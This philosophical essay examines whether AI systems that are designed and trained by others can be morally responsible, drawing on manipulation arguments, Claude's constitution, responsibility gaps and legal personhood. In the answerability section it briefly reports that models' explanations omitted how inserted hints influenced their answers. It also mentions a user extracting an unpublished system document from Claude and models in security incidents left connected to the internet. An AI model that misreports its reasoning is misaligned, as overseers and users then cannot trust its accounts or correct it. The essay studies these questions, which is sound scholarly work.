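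Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a pothole could be the causal source of a crash, yet a distracted driver would still be to blame. Gudmunsen therefore counts only other agents' actions as sources that remove responsibility. By this standard, most AI systems are not responsible, because people gave them their only function. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to make a responsible machine is to let it evolve. But if Diana had picked the atoms by lottery and happened to get the same zygote, Ernie would count as responsible, though he would have had no more say in what he became. Gudmunsen's condition is a better test of whether somebody else shares responsibility than of how much control an agent has.

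Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design with covert manipulation, but allows that a machine might have enough freedom to be responsible if its designers set only abstract, high-level aims. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) goes further, arguing that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories make them much harder to design. That seems right as a claim about what is possible. Compatibilists who accept that Ernie is responsible have no reason to deny that a machine with the same abilities is too.

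### Training and upbringing

Parents also try to give their children particular values, and we do not usually think this excuses the children when they grow up. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents, which do not reflect any one set of values. Alignment training then discourages some of the responses the model would otherwise give and encourages others, often based on people's judgements about which are better.

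Alignment training is more like making Ernie than brainwashing Beth if, after the first stage, the model could imitate all kinds of characters but had no settled values to override. Replacing values an agent had held for years would be closer to what the dean did to Beth.

Anthropic is unusually open about what it wants its models to value. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values the company intends Claude to have and says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company wants Claude to reason about values in new situations, not only follow fixed limits. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), which announced the document, says that it mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

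*The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats Claude's training as a kind of moral education, and in one respect it is closer to education than to what the dean did. Claude's training includes the reasons for the values it teaches, whereas the brainwashers gave Beth no reasons and kept their work secret from her. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an earlier version of the constitution before Anthropic had published it.

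A system may be able to recite the reasons for a value without being free to reject it. A child hears reasons from her parents, friends, teachers and books, and eventually leaves home. Anthropic, by contrast, decides which reasons Claude trains on, and it can retrain a model that comes to the wrong conclusions. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to put a high priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. That is a sensible precaution, but it means Claude lacks the independence we expect of an adult. Rozenshtein notes that the constitution makes Anthropic's official decisions the final authority and ranks the company above the businesses and individuals who use Claude.

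The philosophers Bartek Chomanski and Maciej Musiał, whom Gudmunsen discusses, object to any attempt to design an artificial person. Chomanski imagines AI servants whose makers give them such a strong desire to serve that no other life could appeal to them. He calls this manipulative because the makers leave the servants no real say in how they live. Musiał thinks nobody could intentionally design a person without manipulating them. This is a criticism of the makers, who could be guilty of manipulation even if a servant were responsible for how it treated people.

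A bad upbringing also affects how we judge people, even when it leaves their abilities intact. Gary Watson wrote about Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys after a life of abuse, cruelty and prisons. Watson did not suggest that this history had destroyed Harris's capacity for responsible action, but he thought that knowing about it makes us ambivalent about blaming him. If a company trained a conscious machine to be ruthless, we might be just as ambivalent about blaming the machine, but much less so about blaming the company.

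### Understanding, answering and minding

Even if being made and trained by others does not excuse a machine, that alone does not make it responsible. A spider hunts for its own ends, and nobody blames it. Courtenage says that responsible agents must control what they do, act intentionally, and know both what their actions will cause and that the result would be harmful. Young children often fail the last condition, because they may know that pushing someone will make her fall without fully grasping why that is wrong.

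Philosophers disagree about what this understanding requires. Raffaele Rodogno, whom Hakli and Mäkelä cite, argues that it requires feelings, because understanding that an act is wrong includes knowing when guilt or anger would be appropriate. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) appeals to John Searle's Chinese Room argument that a system could produce all the right answers without understanding them. A reasons-responsive theorist would ask instead whether a model recognises the same wrong in unfamiliar cases. By that standard, current models have some moral understanding, but it is patchy. Gudmunsen adds that an agent that merely defers to other people's moral judgements is not responsible for them, even if the judgements are right.

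Being answerable means being able to explain one's reasons and defend or withdraw them when someone objects. A language model can write an explanation, but the explanation may leave out what affected its answer. In the experiments with inserted hints, the models' explanations did not mention the hints' influence. People also misreport their reasons, so a machine's account need not be perfect, but it must be accurate enough that criticising the stated reason could change the machine's behaviour.

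Blame is also supposed to matter to the one we blame. Gogoshin (2021) writes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that one of the usual grounds for denying that robots are responsible is that holding them accountable seems senseless. Robert Sparrow argues that we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. Ville Kokko proposes a weaker condition in a paper at the 2025 AISB convention. Kokko argues that for it to make practical sense to hold an AI responsible, the AI must be able to treat being held responsible as a reason, perhaps because it cares about the moral criticism or because it expects consequences.

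### Desert and improvement

How much of this a machine needs depends on the kind of responsibility we mean. Basic desert, which does not depend on whether blame does any good, is the more demanding kind. An AI system that feels nothing cannot deserve to suffer, because nothing we did could make it suffer. If a machine were conscious, the arguments about Ernie and Plum would matter a great deal. Punishment by its makers would be especially hard to justify if the machine had acted on motives they chose to give it.

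Pereboom rejects basic desert for everyone but keeps a forward-looking kind of responsibility. On his view, we may confront a wrongdoer and ask him to explain himself in order to protect people, help him become better, and repair his relationships with those he wronged. None of these aims requires the wrongdoer to be the ultimate source of his character. In *Remaking responsibility*, Fost and Coventry (2013) argue more boldly that free will, if it existed, would undermine coherent systems of justice. Criticism and penalties can improve conduct only if they are among its causes.

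Protection easily applies to machines, but also to things that are not agents. A company can shut down a dangerous AI system, just as a city can close a dangerous bridge. Moral improvement requires more. Suppose the customer-service agent wrongly refuses a refund, and the customer points out that it ignored the courier's record. If it checks the record, admits the mistake and pays her, it has treated her criticism as a reason. But its weights have not changed, so it may make the same mistake with the next customer unless the program saves a note of what it learned.

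The developers could also retrain the model. If they only reward different behaviour, they are repairing the model rather than persuading it. Training on explanations is somewhat closer to persuasion, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it can improve a model's conduct in situations the training did not cover. Reconciliation is the hardest aim to apply. A company may run thousands of copies with the same weights, and it is unclear which of them owes the customer an apology, or what an apology would commit the others to. Forward-looking responsibility could therefore fit an AI agent in part, and would fit better if the agent had lasting memory and commitments. Basic desert, if anyone can have it, would require far more.

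### Who answers for the harm

People want someone held responsible when an AI system hurts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose acts have clear and direct consequences, and that computers complicate this. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold manufacturers or operators responsible for what a machine does because they can control and foresee it. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, they may be unable to do either. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the machine is not a suitable target either.

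The responsibility gap and the manipulation argument rely on conflicting assumptions about how much control developers have. If developers control a system as tightly as Diana controlled Ernie's future, the system has its best excuse, but there is no gap, because the developers can answer for what it does. If they cannot predict or control it, there may be a gap, but it is much less plausible that they manipulated the system into acting as it did. It is therefore inconsistent to excuse the system because its developers controlled it while also excusing the developers because they did not. Even a system its developers did not control may not be responsible, however, since it may lack moral understanding.

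One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for using something they know to be unpredictable. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground knows it might bite a child, even if he can't foresee which one. This reply works well for recklessness, but less well when everyone took reasonable care and a wholly new kind of harm occurred.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent responsibility gaps by design. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains their two conditions, which build on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons ("tracking"), and its conduct must be linked to people in the chain of control who can take responsibility for it ("tracing"). A hospital could meet the second condition by appointing a doctor who understands what its diagnostic system can do and has the authority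 to overrule it. Appointing her would only give the hospital someone to blame if she had thirty seconds for each case and no way to check the system's answers.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that people and robots could not together form a single responsible agent. We hold companies responsible although people designed them, so they may seem to be a precedent for holding artificial systems responsible. Courtenage, however, thinks companies qualify because their human members make the choices. Much of the practical problem can be solved without deciding such questions. For example, a court can order a company to compensate people harmed by its product even if nobody at the company deserves blame.

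An article on AIhub warns of an "accountability vacuum", which arises when many people each control part of a system, when it acts too fast for anyone to step in, and when existing law does not fit the case. It adds that attributing a failure to a system's autonomy draws attention away from human decisions about training, permissions and use. In Anthropic's security incidents, for example, calling the models autonomous would leave out the configuration error that left them connected to the internet.

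Paul Verschure thinks the law has a deeper problem, which he calls the "agency gap". Much of neuroscience and philosophy treats free will as an illusion, he says, while law and ethics assume people are responsible agents. He told RUVID that legislators are trying to regulate a ghost in machines and an illusion in humans, and that neither side can define an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* also finds that current discussions of AI don't use the word in a single, clear way. But courts have long judged people without a general definition, by asking whether the defendant was asleep, under threat or able to understand what he was doing. The lack of a definition is more serious for machines, because nobody has agreed which of these tests apply to them.

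Some people propose making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). For example, if an AI system were the only party a victim could sue, and it owned nothing, its maker would escape liability and the victim would get no compensation. A law could avoid this by keeping the maker liable as well. Rights raise a separate issue, because an AI system that could suffer might need protection even if it were responsible for nothing.

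*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* likewise insists that responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that build and use AI. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) supports this position by arguing that if the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve society, only humans should be held to account. This is persuasive for current systems, since a company responds to fines and its software does not. But if criticism one day improved an AI agent's conduct as reliably as it improves a person's, the same purpose would favour holding the agent to account alongside its makers.

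### What the public thinks

Most people do not seem to think that machines have free will. List cites a 2024 study of public opinion on this by Aníbal Astobiza and describes the answer as broadly negative. Ordinary people's judgements, as reported in the symposium on Sapolsky's book, fit the soft-line reply, since most participants treated control by a drug and a brain implant differently from the influence of genes and culture. We can't tell from either result whether people would excuse an adult whom someone had designed before birth.

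People's reactions to a particular machine may also differ from their general opinions. *A Moral Agency Framework* cites growing evidence, including a 2025 study by Ladak and colleagues, that people ascribe moral status to AI systems based on their interactions with them. Moral status differs from responsibility, but this evidence suggests that designers can influence how people see a machine. The paper concludes that design choices are moral acts when they make people more likely to mistake a system for a moral agent. For example, a company could give its customer-service agent a friendly name and have it write that it takes full responsibility for a lost refund, and a customer who accepts the apology may never ask who set the refund policy.
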